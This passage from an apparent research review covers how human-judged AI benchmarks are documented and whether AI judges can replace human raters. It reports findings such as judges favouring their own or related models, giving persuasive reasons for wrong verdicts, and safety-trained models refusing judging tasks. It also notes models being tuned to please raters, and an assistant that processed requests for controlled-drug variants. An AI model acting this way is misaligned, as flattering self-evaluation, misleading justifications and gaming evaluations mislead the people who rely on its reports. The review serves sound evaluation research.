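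| What researchers did with the judgements | Raters' background (71%), agreement (46%), treatment of disagreements (30%), limitations (18%), number of items used to measure agreement (17%), standard errors or similar statistics (10%), removal of poor ratings (6%) |

The median paper included 7 of the 20 details. Only five papers had more than 13, and none had all 20. Not every detail applies to every study. If raters settle their differences by discussion, for example, an agreement coefficient may be unnecessary. But Mei and colleagues expected most studies to be able to report 15 or 16.

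Although 98% of the papers named their criteria, only 52% gave any instructions. This gap is especially damaging because a name such as "coherence" has had at least eight meanings in this field, and without the instructions a reader can't tell which one the raters had in mind. The lack of power analysis also matters because many of the evaluations are small. Among papers that gave the figures, the median was 170 items and three raters. A comparison of two models needs 194 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference, so even 170 independent votes would be slightly too few.

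The other audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers a longer period and more kinds of work. It includes tasks in which people label data to build a dataset, as well as tasks in which they judge model outputs. It treats each task separately, since one paper may use experts for one task and crowd workers for another. Twelve researchers first coded 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand, then used these to test six language models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then extracted details of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

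Most descriptions included the number of items (86.0%) and something about the raters' expertise (86.5%). Far fewer included guidelines that would let someone repeat the task (34.1%), the raters' proficiency in the language (24.0%) or any training they had received (18.7%).

Throughout the period, papers documented evaluations of models less well than datasets, more often omitting information on recruitment, payment, training and quality control. One likely reason is that the labels are the main product of a dataset paper, whereas a human evaluation often fills one table near the end of a paper about a new model. But as Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out, that table often supports the paper's central claim.

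Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech, bias and humour were not systematically better documented, although the raters' background matters more for these topics. Across the whole collection, only 8.3% of the tasks published since 2022 included information on the raters' gender, and 0.7% on their political orientation. Readers can rarely tell from a paper whose values a set of ethical judgements reflects.

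### Why the two audits disagree

The two audits found almost the same rate of reporting for the number of items, at 85% and 86%, but very different rates for recruitment, mainly because they defined it differently. Mei and colleagues found recruitment reported in 35% of papers, counting only named platforms, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found it in 90.4% of tasks, counting any stated type of rater, such as crowd workers, students or the researchers themselves. "Three graduate students rated the summaries" therefore counts only in the second audit. It identifies the type of rater but leaves out how the researchers found the students and whether they were the researchers' own.

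For guidelines, by contrast, Mei and colleagues used the more lenient definition. They accepted any description of the task or instructions and found one in 52% of papers, while the 34.1% figure includes only papers with guidelines complete enough for someone to repeat the task. The share also depends on the period covered. Under the stricter definition, it rose from 20.1% in 2018–2021 to 39.8% in 2022–2025.

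The auditors did not always agree among themselves about what a paper contained. When two of Kunilovskaya's coders read the same paper, they gave the same answer 79.2% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.585 over all categories. The average hides a wide range:

| What the coders looked for | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Raters' age | 0.95 |
| Rate of pay | 0.91 |
| Level of expertise | 0.35 |
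| Guidelines sufficient to repeat the task | 0.33 |
| Filtering of ratings after collection | 0.19 |

Coders agreed on plain facts, such as an hourly wage, but disagreed when they had to interpret a description. Mei and colleagues had a similar experience. On yes-or-no questions, their three junior coders matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time (kappa 0.51), but this check covered only five papers.

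Unclear papers probably explain part of this moderate agreement, since two researchers who know the field should be able to agree on whether a paper contains enough instructions to repeat a task. But the auditors' categories may be unclear too, because "enough" is a matter of judgement. The coefficients may also overstate agreement, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues dropped 20 of their original 61 papers. In some of these, coders could not agree on how many tasks there were, and others had more than three tasks that were hard to code.

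The 34.1% for guidelines is therefore approximate, especially because a language model did the final count. In 71.9% of cases on this question, the model's answer matched the one the coders had agreed on after discussion. Such errors are too small to explain the contrast between the 86% of tasks that report the number of items and the 19% that give information on training. Both audits probably make reporting look better than it is. Mei and colleagues gave credit for a single vague sentence, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mention human annotation or evaluation in the title or abstract. Those papers may describe it more fully than others do.

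### What changed after the 2022 checklist

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist. It prompts authors to consider their data, their use of human annotators and the ethics of their work. The checklist looks successful in a simple comparison of the years before and after. The share of tasks with usable guidelines doubled, the share with information on training rose from 12.9% to 21.0%, and the share with the total number of raters rose from 49.5% to 68.4%.

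However, reporting was already improving before 2022. To separate the checklist's effect from that trend, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score:

score = details reported / details that apply to the task.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues then extended the 2018–2021 trend forward and compared it with the scores in later years. Scores jumped slightly in 2022, but afterwards they rose more slowly than the earlier trend predicted. This may be partly because evaluations of models, which tend to have lower scores, became more common, but that can't be the whole explanation, because scores for datasets levelled off at about the same time. They suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, partly because NeurIPS, another leading conference, had introduced a similar one in 2021.

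The analysis shows no clear jump, but the checklist may still have helped. The analysis relies on four yearly averages before the change and four after, and it has no comparison group of conferences without a checklist. The straight line is also a demanding standard, because a score that can't exceed 1 has to level off eventually. Among the details that matter for human-judged benchmarks, the share of tasks with a stated method for resolving disagreements rose only from 22.6% to 24.4%, and the share with any filtering of ratings after collection fell from 28.1% to 23.9%.

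### HEDS 3.0, a form for the evaluation itself

Unlike a checklist, which reminds authors to think about a subject, a datasheet gives them a specific place to record each fact. The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), which labs used to record their repeat evaluations in the ReproHum project, dates from 2021. Belz and Thomson (2025) revised it in *HEDS 3.0* after years of use. For example, they replaced one broad question about the type of raters with four, on expertise, payment, whether the researchers knew any raters beforehand, and whether any researchers were raters themselves. The form has five sections.

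| Section | Examples of what researchers enter |
|---|---|
| 1. Reference and resources | Where to find the paper and the materials |
| 2. Evaluated systems | Type of input and output, task, languages |
| 3. Outputs, raters and design | How they selected the outputs, how they recruited and trained the raters, what the raters saw |
| 4. Quality criteria | The definition and question given to raters, the scale, how they combined the answers, agreement |
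| 5. Ethics | Which committee approved the study, whether it involved personal data |

Researchers complete section 4 once for every criterion. They copy in the exact question that raters saw and match the criterion to a standard name, such as one from the QCET taxonomy. The match depends more on the question than on the criterion's original name. If the form had the heading "Coherence" but the question was "Is this text free of grammatical errors?", the standard name would have to refer to grammar. This addresses the confusion that Howcroft and colleagues found.

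Researchers can also complete a HEDS datasheet for an evaluation that produces comments instead of numbers. They can enter "N/A" for the size of the scale, choose "qualitative feedback" as the form of response, and state that they did not combine the responses.

The form still has no separate questions on the names and versions of the models, the number of people who rated each output, or the order in which raters saw the outputs. Researchers can describe the raters' background in an open text box, with the number of people in each subgroup, but there is no question on whether those subgroups judged differently, which may be the most important result for a benchmark on ethics.

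Belz and Thomson recommend filling in the form before the evaluation starts and registering it publicly. Researchers would then have to explain any later change, such as a decision to keep only one rater's scores.

### BenchmarkCards, a summary for choosing a benchmark

HEDS describes one evaluation in detail, whereas a BenchmarkCard is a summary that helps people find and choose a benchmark. The BenchmarkCard template by Sokol and colleagues has 30 fields in six sections.

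| Section | Fields |
|---|---|
| Benchmark details | Name, overview, data type, domains, languages, similar benchmarks, resources |
| Purpose and users | Goal, audience, tasks, limitations, out-of-scope uses |
| Data | Source, size, format, annotation |
| Methodology | Methods, metrics, calculation, interpretation, baseline results, validation |
| Targeted risks | Risk categories, matching entries in IBM's AI Risk Atlas, demographic analysis, potential harm |
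| Ethical and legal considerations | Privacy, data licensing, consent, compliance with regulations |

Sokol and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini draft 100 cards from published papers, and used the drafts in two studies. In one, they interviewed ten people who evaluate models, eight of them doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Participants described how they choose benchmarks and then commented on a sample card. They liked its structure and brevity, but more than half wanted examples of the data and explicit comparisons with similar benchmarks. One participant would not trust annotators from outside chemistry to label a chemistry dataset, so wanted to know who the annotators were.

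For the other study, the researchers emailed the benchmarks' creators and received 25 responses. Most praised the format, and the researchers conclude that the creators largely confirmed the cards' accuracy. But only 10 of the 25 said that everything was correct or needed at most minor clarification. Others corrected dataset sizes and descriptions of methods and of how people or models had labelled the data. The studies show that people like such cards, but not that the cards help them choose better benchmarks, because nobody compared choices made with and without one.

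The studies also don't show that the template suits human-judged benchmarks. Sokol and colleagues write that it accommodates them, and the "methods" field has room to explain that people rate the outputs. But the template defines "metrics" as quantitative measures and "calculation" as precise formulas and procedures, which would cover a mean rating but not a set of themes from raters' comments. The "annotation" field describes how people or programs labelled the dataset before any model answered, while the judgements that matter in a human-judged benchmark come afterwards. The privacy and consent fields also concern the dataset, so nothing prompts authors to explain what they told the raters or how they protect the raters' identities.

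The two worked examples don't help with these problems because both benchmarks use automatic scoring. Crowd workers checked the questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, but a rule determines whether a model's answer is correct or biased. For RealToxicityPrompts, a classifier scores the outputs. So neither card had to include what raters were asked about an output or how often they agreed.

In the text accompanying the template, Sokol and colleagues invite authors to use the "targeted risks" section to document annotation criteria, the demographics considered and their method for resolving disagreements. The template has no separate fields for the criteria or the method, though, and the section is optional for benchmarks that measure only performance, so someone documenting a coherence benchmark could skip it. Since authors may adapt the template, the simplest solution is to add a section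 on raters or link to a completed HEDS form under "resources".

### A short record for an invented benchmark

A useful record can be much shorter than a full datasheet. The benchmark and all the figures in the example below are invented. The benchmark compares two models' advice on family and money, including questions like the one about the brother's loan.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare the coherence and moral acceptability of everyday advice; not suitable for judging legal or medical advice |
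| Prompts | 200 questions in English, written by adult volunteers |
| Outputs | One reply per prompt from models A and B (400 in total); exact versions, settings and dates in the data file |
| Coherence question | "Do the sentences in this reply fit together? Ignore whether you agree with the advice." From 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) |
| Coherence raters | 12 professional editors, recruited by advertisement; one hour of training; 100 replies each, so 3 ratings per reply |
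| Ethics question | "Is it morally acceptable to give this advice?" Yes or no, with an optional comment |
| Ethics raters | 100 adults from an online panel, 50 each in countries C and D; two practice items; 40 replies each, so 5 ratings per reply from each country |
| What raters saw | The prompt and one reply, without the model's name, in a different random order for each rater |
| Payment and checks | €15 an hour; five control items each; researchers replaced four raters who failed more than one |
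| Sample size | 200 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a true coherence difference of 0.2, if the difference between the models' ratings on a prompt has a standard deviation of 1.0, as in the pilot |
| Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58 for coherence and 0.24 for ethics |
| Coherence result | Means of 4.1 for A and 3.8 for B; difference 0.3 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.44) |
| Ethics result | Country C: 88% "yes" for A and 86% for B. Country D: 58% for A and 79% for B |
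| Available data | Prompts, replies, instructions, rating forms and individual ratings; the raters' country is the only personal detail |
| Limitations | One reply per prompt, one language, two countries; sample size planned for coherence only |

The record shows that B's lead in the overall ethics results, 82.5% to A's 73%, comes entirely from country D. A reader with only the overall results might conclude that people in general prefer B's advice. The record also helps explain the low alpha for ethics, because part of the disagreement is between countries. A reader who has the individual ratings and comments can investigate whether the rest reflects different values or an unclear question. The wording of that question shows that raters judged whether the advice was acceptable, not whether it might harm someone.

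Without the entry on sample size, a reader might also treat model A's lead of two percentage points on ethics in country C as a finding. The researchers did not plan the study to detect a difference that small.

### The costs, and what a form can't guarantee

The most obvious drawback of HEDS 3.0 is the time it takes to fill in. It has 62 questions for an evaluation with one criterion, and 21 more for each further criterion. The invented benchmark would have 83 questions, and a study with ten criteria, like the one at Fraunhofer, would have 251. Many are multiple-choice or take a few words, and some answers repeat from one criterion to the next. Belz and Thomson acknowledge the effort and say it falls substantially with each use, but they give no measured times.

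Mei and colleagues recommend a shorter format, a single paragraph with the essential details, and provide one about their own audit as a model. They accept that a team may reasonably put speed before thorough documentation, as long as it makes that choice explicit. The easiest time to save instructions, rating forms and recruitment messages is while the evaluation is running, because the researchers have to create them anyway. They may be lost later. ReproHum found cases where graduate students had left and nobody had kept their files.

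Language models can draft the documentation, but the responses to the BenchmarkCards drafts suggest that authors still have to check every entry.

Publishing details about raters can reveal who they are. If a paper gives the age, gender and nationality of 12 raters from one department, their colleagues may recognise some of them. Publishing individual ratings then also exposes those people's opinions. On moral questions, these opinions may reveal religious or political beliefs, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. HEDS includes a question about such data, and researchers who answer yes must explain how they protected it.

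Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting raters' age, gender, nationality and political orientation for subjective tasks where these could affect the judgements, but warn against collecting sensitive information when it is unnecessary or unsafe. Researchers can decide in advance which characteristics they will analyse, collect only those, and publish results for groups large enough to hide individuals. They should tell raters what will become public before rating begins. The invented record follows this approach by releasing only the raters' country, so nobody can later check whether age or religion explains the disagreement.

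A completed form can also be wrong. Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill in checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers. Some errors are honest mistakes, as in one ReproHum case where the researchers wrongly believed they had shuffled the items and so would have reported a random order on any form.

Even papers about documentation contain inconsistencies. In the conference checklist at the end of the BenchmarkCards paper, Sokol and colleagues state that a review board approved each study, but the section they cite mentions approval only for the interviews. Mei and colleagues report 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 on yes-or-no questions in their model paragraph, but 81% and 0.51 in their methods section.

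Language models could make routine checks affordable. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent €8,300 extracting details from 1,995 candidate papers, about €4 each. At that price, a conference could check every submission for missing details and contradictory numbers. But a program that reads only the paper can't discover that items reported as shuffled were actually shown in a fixed order. Someone would need the files that raters received, the code that assigned the items and the individual ratings to find that out.

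## Can an AI model replace the human raters?

AI judges are slightly more common than human raters in recent papers on text generation. It is hard to test whether their judgements are good enough, because a human-judged benchmark has no answer key.

### How an AI judge works

An AI judge receives much the same form as a human rater. For the loan reply, the prompt might be:

> Below are a user's question and an assistant's reply. Rate the coherence of the reply, meaning how well its sentences fit together. Ignore whether you agree with the advice. Give 5 if every sentence fits with the others, 3 if one sentence contradicts the rest and 1 if the reply makes no sense. Answer with a single number.

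The question and the reply come next in the prompt. For a relative judgement, designers include two replies and tell the judge to answer "A", "B" or "tie". They can also ask it to give its reasons before its verdict.

A program then has to turn the judge's answer into a score. The same judge may answer 3 on one run and 4 on the next, so Murugadoss and colleagues averaged 20 answers per item. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If the model assigns 0.1 to "2", 0.6 to "3" and 0.3 to "4", the score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2.

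Some AI judges don't answer in the requested form. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 models compare 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. On average, the judges followed the format exactly in 77% of their outputs, and a program that accepted looser formatting could extract a verdict from 90.5%. The researchers counted the rest as errors.

### Checking a judge against people

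To validate an AI judge, designers have people rate a sample of the items and measure how often the judge agrees with them. Human ratings are the usual standard because the benchmark is meant to measure quality as people see it. The rate at which two people agree serves as a rough target, since a judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made AI judges popular. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of the comparisons on MT-Bench questions, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when the two models performed similarly to nearly 100% when they performed very differently, so an AI judge is least dependable on close comparisons, where careful judgment is most needed.

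Three years later, the best agreement on the same test was still 85%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges available by April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The highest kappa on MT-Bench was only 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap between the two measures to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. But with that much chance agreement, 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably explain much of the gap, because the percentage excludes items that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them.

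Newer AI judges are much better at recognising correct answers, despite the lack of progress on MT-Bench. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 83% agreement between the human raters on MT-Bench, or 0.48 by Krippendorff's alpha, which leaves a better judge little room to score higher. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. The JudgeBench results don't show how well newer judges rate coherence or ethics.

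An AI judge that agrees with people more than they agree with one another isn't necessarily better than a person. In the drug discovery study by Granqvist and colleagues, the judges seemed to reach this level of agreement, but the researchers warn that the comparison is uneven. They compared each judge with the experts' majority vote, but compared the experts with one another in pairs. Suppose every rater independently gives the typical answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Two raters then agree on 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²), but any one of them agrees with the majority of five others on about 77%. An AI judge exactly as good as one rater would also score 77%, and would seem better than the humans.

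### Large differences between tasks and criteria

The broadest test of AI judges is JUDGE-BENCH, which is unrelated to JudgeBench. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 existing datasets, which together contain over 70,000 items rated by people. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results. The last column estimates how well a single person's ratings match the combined ratings of all the raters.

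| What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Quality of replies in conversations (Topical Chat) | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of chatbot replies (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

No model was best on every criterion. For instance, two Mixtral models matched people most closely on coherence, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 matched them most closely on verbosity. All the models matched human ratings less well on text written by models, which is what benchmarks need them to judge, than on text written by people. Based on these results, Bavaresco and colleagues advised validating a judge on each new task. The models they tested are now old, but this advice doesn't depend on their age.

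Recent results for coherence and relevance are moderately good. Narayanan had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, rate the SummEval summaries. Its scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.57 for coherence and 0.59 for relevance. One expert's scores correlated with the other experts' at 0.72 and 0.60 respectively, so the model came close to an expert on relevance but not on coherence. Granqvist and colleagues tested the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro on structural clarity, which is similar to coherence. It differed from the majority of experts on 4 of 30 answers and was too generous each time. The experts rated none of the answers as unclear, so the test couldn't show whether the model would recognise an unclear one.

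*PRIMEAPE* defines relevance as how well a reply completes the user's request, which is closer to usefulness than to SummEval's definition, the choice of important facts. Mikhailov and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to the answers "A", "B" and "tie", however often people chose each. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.5 on relevance, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.0. Only one person labelled each pair, so it is unclear how high a second person would have scored.

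Asking human raters about each criterion separately can reduce the influence of an overall impression. Separate questions didn't help these AI judges. They made almost no difference when the judges gave only verdicts, and they lowered the average score by 3 points when the judges also gave reasons.

Model judges do worst on safety and ethics. In *PRIMEAPE*, people called 94.6% of pairs equally safe, but many judges picked a winner anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.1, not far above the 39.4 for always answering "tie", and only four of the 12 judges beat that baseline. In JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o agreed with people on the DICES conversations less often than chance would predict, hence the negative kappa. Bavaresco and colleagues partly blame safety training, which makes models refuse such tasks or explain instead of answering. A difference in the questions may also have contributed, because the human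 label combined answers to many specific questions, whereas the judges gave one overall verdict.

These tests concern harm, which is only part of ethics. Granqvist and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the "ethical awareness" of their drug discovery assistant, but on only six requests and without human ratings for comparison. The assistant refused the two requests that stated a harmful purpose but processed the four neutrally worded ones, which asked for variants of controlled drugs. The researchers are unsure whether their criterion is strict enough to catch such failures.

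### Order, length and the judge's own style

AI judges have some of the same biases as human raters. The easiest to measure is a preference for the reply shown first or second. Designers show each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should pick the first reply 50% of the time. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that figure and Gemini 3.1 Pro was within four. GPT-5.4 was off by about 8 points, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was off by 19.

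A judge can change its verdicts when the replies swap places and still show no overall preference for either position, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no overall preference in *PRIMEAPE*, yet about 13% of its verdicts changed. Repeating a test in the same order doesn't reveal the problem. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent from run to run (0.99 out of 1) despite its strong position bias. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a win only if the same reply wins twice.

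Studies disagree on whether AI judges favor longer replies. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a reply's extra length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. This is surprising because longer replies are often better and people tend to prefer them, so the study's measure may have missed something. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with people on the same pairs and found that the judges chose the longer reply 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. On overall quality, the difference disappeared when the replies had similar lengths and grew to 9 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. The longer replies may also have differed in content, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length.

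The third bias is self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models' outputs. Mikhailov and colleagues also looked for favouritism towards related models. They found it in 9 of the 12 combinations of judge and model they tested, with an effect of 5 to 11 percentage points. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness and weakest for safety. GPT-5 favoured replies from GPT-4 by 11 points, while Llama 3.3 slightly disfavoured its own. A company that judges its products with its own model may therefore get flattering results.

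Using several AI judges from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they make many of the same mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human rater disagreed. The five judges' majority vote did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

Other biases have been tested less on current models. For *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), researchers added invented citations to wrong answers, or formatted the wrong answers professionally and left the correct ones plain. Such tests are useful because the researchers know in advance which answer should win.

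### When the human ratings are the problem

A judge model evaluated against human ratings scores well if it copies the raters' faults, so the choice of raters matters. On SummEval, which has separate expert and crowd ratings, the Qwen judge that matched the experts fairly well had correlations of only 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowd workers on coherence and relevance. Narayanan also tested five smaller versions of the model. Average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while average agreement with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

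Each crowd worker's ratings correlated with the others' at more than 0.6, so the workers were not answering at random. But their ratings depended partly on the article being summarized and hardly at all on the system that wrote the summary. A halo effect doesn't fully explain this, because even the workers' overall impressions were almost unrelated to the experts'. Narayanan points out that the comparison doesn't prove the experts right. Still, an AI judge trained to copy these workers would be useless for ranking the systems, however well it agreed with them.

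An AI judge may also disagree with human raters because it detected something they missed. In Granqvist and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was stricter than the experts in all seven cases where they differed on completeness. In four of these, it withheld full marks because a table lacked a required column. In two of those four, an expert had noted the missing column but still marked the answer complete. The model applied the criteria literally, while the experts considered whether the answer was useful. Both approaches are defensible, and an agreement figure can't show which one suits the benchmark.

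Asking people to reconsider doesn't settle such cases. In the MT-Bench study, people who disagreed with GPT-4 found its judgement reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own choice 34% of the time. They may have recognised a mistake, or GPT-4's judgement may have misled them. In *PRIMEAPE*, model judges gave coherent reasons even for wrong verdicts. In 87% of cases, annotators who read only the reasons for a wrong verdict could tell which reply the judge had chosen. The reasons supported the human choice in only 2% of cases.

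Designers can partly test AI judges without human raters by planting faults in text, such as shuffling a summary's sentences or adding a contradiction to a reply. They then know which version is less coherent. This works less well for ethics, because people may disagree about whether a planted change is a fault.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Validation usually assumes that each item has one correct rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when a single rater considers several ratings reasonable. A rater asked whether the loan reply is harmful might think that both "yes" and "no" are defensible, depending on what counts as harm, but a form that allows only one answer would not record this.

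Suppose 100 people judge the reply, and those who consider both answers reasonable split evenly when they have to choose. Two AI judges also rate it 100 times each. Judge X treats "yes", "no" or both as reasonable exactly as often as the people do, but always chooses "yes" in the last case. Judge Y never treats both as reasonable.

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are | Say "yes" if forced to choose | Consider "yes" reasonable |
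|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Judge X | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Judge Y | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

With forced choices, judge Y matches the people perfectly, while judge X's majority answer is the opposite. Suppose a developer wants to block any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call harmful. This reply should be blocked, since 60 people consider "yes" reasonable. Judge X would block it and judge Y would let it through, so a developer who validated the judges in the usual way would choose the wrong one. The developer couldn't detect the mistake from the people's forced answers alone, because the same 45 "yes" answers could come from people who considered only that answer reasonable.

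Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. In an example on toxic comments, the best judge ranked second to last under forced choice. However, the datasets contained only forced choices from people, so these results depend on the researchers' simulation of how often people would have accepted a second answer.

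They recommend adding a "maybe" or "tie" option with clear instructions for when to use it. If that is impossible, raters can select every answer they consider reasonable. For existing data, designers can collect both forced choices and these multiple selections on a small sample. In the simulations, 100 items were enough to do almost as well. Where only forced choices exist, comparing the full distributions of answers is better than comparing the majority answers.

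### The case for replacement and the case against

The strongest practical argument for AI judges is cost. Bavaresco and colleagues spent about $565 on GPT-4o experiments covering tens of thousands of items. The *PRIMEAPE* annotators earned $25 an hour and took 12 minutes per pair, so five judgements with written reasons cost about $5. A small team can easily run an AI judge every night but can't afford to have people rate every new version of a model.

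AI judges are also more consistent than people. Granqvist and colleagues ran each judge three times on the same 30 questions, and the runs agreed with a kappa of 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5. The human experts' agreement with their own earlier ratings was only about 0.69. An AI judge doesn't get tired, and another team can use exactly the same prompt but can rarely hire the same raters.

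That repeatability lasts only while the model stays the same. Companies update or retire the models they host, sometimes without notice, and a benchmark's scores may then change even though the outputs being rated haven't. Results also depend on how the prompt is worded. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of their prompt on each combination of language and criterion, and the same judge came first under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, the Collective Intelligence Project similarly warns that rewording the question can change an essay's score.

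Designers can avoid silent updates by storing a copy of an open model. Alam and colleagues trained small scoring models that always give the same text the same score. But the training labels came from GPT-4.1, so the small models can consistently reproduce its errors.

The most basic objection is that even a perfectly stable AI judge can at best predict what people would accept. If 73% of raters find a model's advice acceptable, that is evidence of what people accept, but if an AI judge approves 73% of the advice, somebody still has to ask people whether they agree. It also matters which people the judge is predicting. In the invented benchmark, raters in countries C and D disagreed about model A's advice, and one verdict per reply can't represent both groups. The people affected by a chatbot also have no reason to accept another model's opinion in place of their own.

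This objection is much weaker for narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains a phone number or contradicts itself. The answers don't depend on whose values count, so an AI judge that has passed a suitable test can replace human raters on these questions.

### Designs that use both

People can decide what matters and have an AI judge check for it, as in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics. The designers still have to test the judge. For *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching, researchers compared three judges with human practitioners on 48 tasks with 875 criteria. They also had the judges score reference answers written by experts. If a judge marks many of those answers as failing, either the judge or the rubric needs review.

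People can also give the judge a small sample of human ratings to learn from. Granqvist and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the experts' ratings of 20 questions as examples. On ten other questions, its agreement with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a measure that gives half credit for a rating one step off. This improvement is 2.5 points out of 40, so it could be partly luck. The judge then rated the remaining 70 questions alone.

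Another design uses people to correct the judge's average. Suppose a judge rates 1,000 replies and gives them a mean of 4.2. People rate a random 100 of these and give a mean of 3.9, where the judge gave the same 100 a mean of 4.3. The judge is about 0.4 too generous, so the corrected mean is

4.2 + (3.9 − 4.3) = 3.8.

How much this helps depends on how closely the judge's ratings track human ratings from one reply to the next. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the differences between judge and human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is roughly √(0.5²/100 + 1²/1,000), or 0.06. The 100 human ratings alone would give 0.10, so adding the judge reduces the error as much as nearly 200 extra human ratings would. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.105, and the designers would get a more precise estimate from the human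 ratings alone.

If people rate only the replies on which several AI judges disagree, to save effort, they will miss the errors that the judges share. Designers therefore also need to have people rate a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree.

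## Are fully quantitative benchmarks more reliable and better documented?

A fully quantitative benchmark doesn't need human raters, so its scoring step never varies. That makes it more reliable in one important respect, but other parts of the process can still go wrong, and its published results often come with very little documentation.

| | Fully quantitative benchmark | Human-judged benchmark |
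|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Prompts, scoring rule and usually an answer key | Prompts, question to raters and method of combining answers, but not the judgements |
| Sources of variation | The model's outputs, its settings and the format of the prompt | The same, plus the raters and how they understand the task |
| Cost of a repeat | Computing time | Computing time for new outputs, plus the raters' time |
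| Comparability over time | Good, until models have seen the questions or nearly all of them score close to 100% | Poor with new raters, who may be stricter; better if the same raters judge old and new outputs together |
| Ways to game it | Training on the questions or tuning a model to their format | Training a model to write what raters like, such as long and confident replies |
| What readers need to know | Version of the benchmark, source of the key, exact prompts, model settings, scoring code | The same where it applies, plus who the raters were, what they were asked and how far they agreed |

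### The same outputs, the same score

A program that scores saved answers by a fixed rule gives them the same score every time, but human markers can score the same work differently. *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, a 2026 paper on AI-run exams, cites a study in which 28 people marked students' computing work with a shared rubric. They hardly agreed with one another and were inconsistent even when they marked the same work again. In a British clinical exam, the strictness of the examiners alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25.

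A fixed scoring rule also makes large studies practical. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks using about 1,050 hours of processor time. The lawyers in JudgmentBench spent 242 hours judging documents from a single model. Although quantitative benchmarks are easy to repeat, Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

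### Answers that change from one try to the next

A scoring rule can't make the model itself consistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. They wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts, and had 18 models answer each prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the usual score for that prompt is c/6. The researchers also calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct:

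c/6 × (c − 1)/5 × (c − 2)/4 × (c − 3)/3.

If five of six answers are correct, the usual score is 0.83, but the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is 0.33. For a whole family, the researchers multiplied the chances for its four prompts. A model that always gets three prompts right, and the fourth five times out of six, scores 96% on single tries and 33% on the stricter measure.

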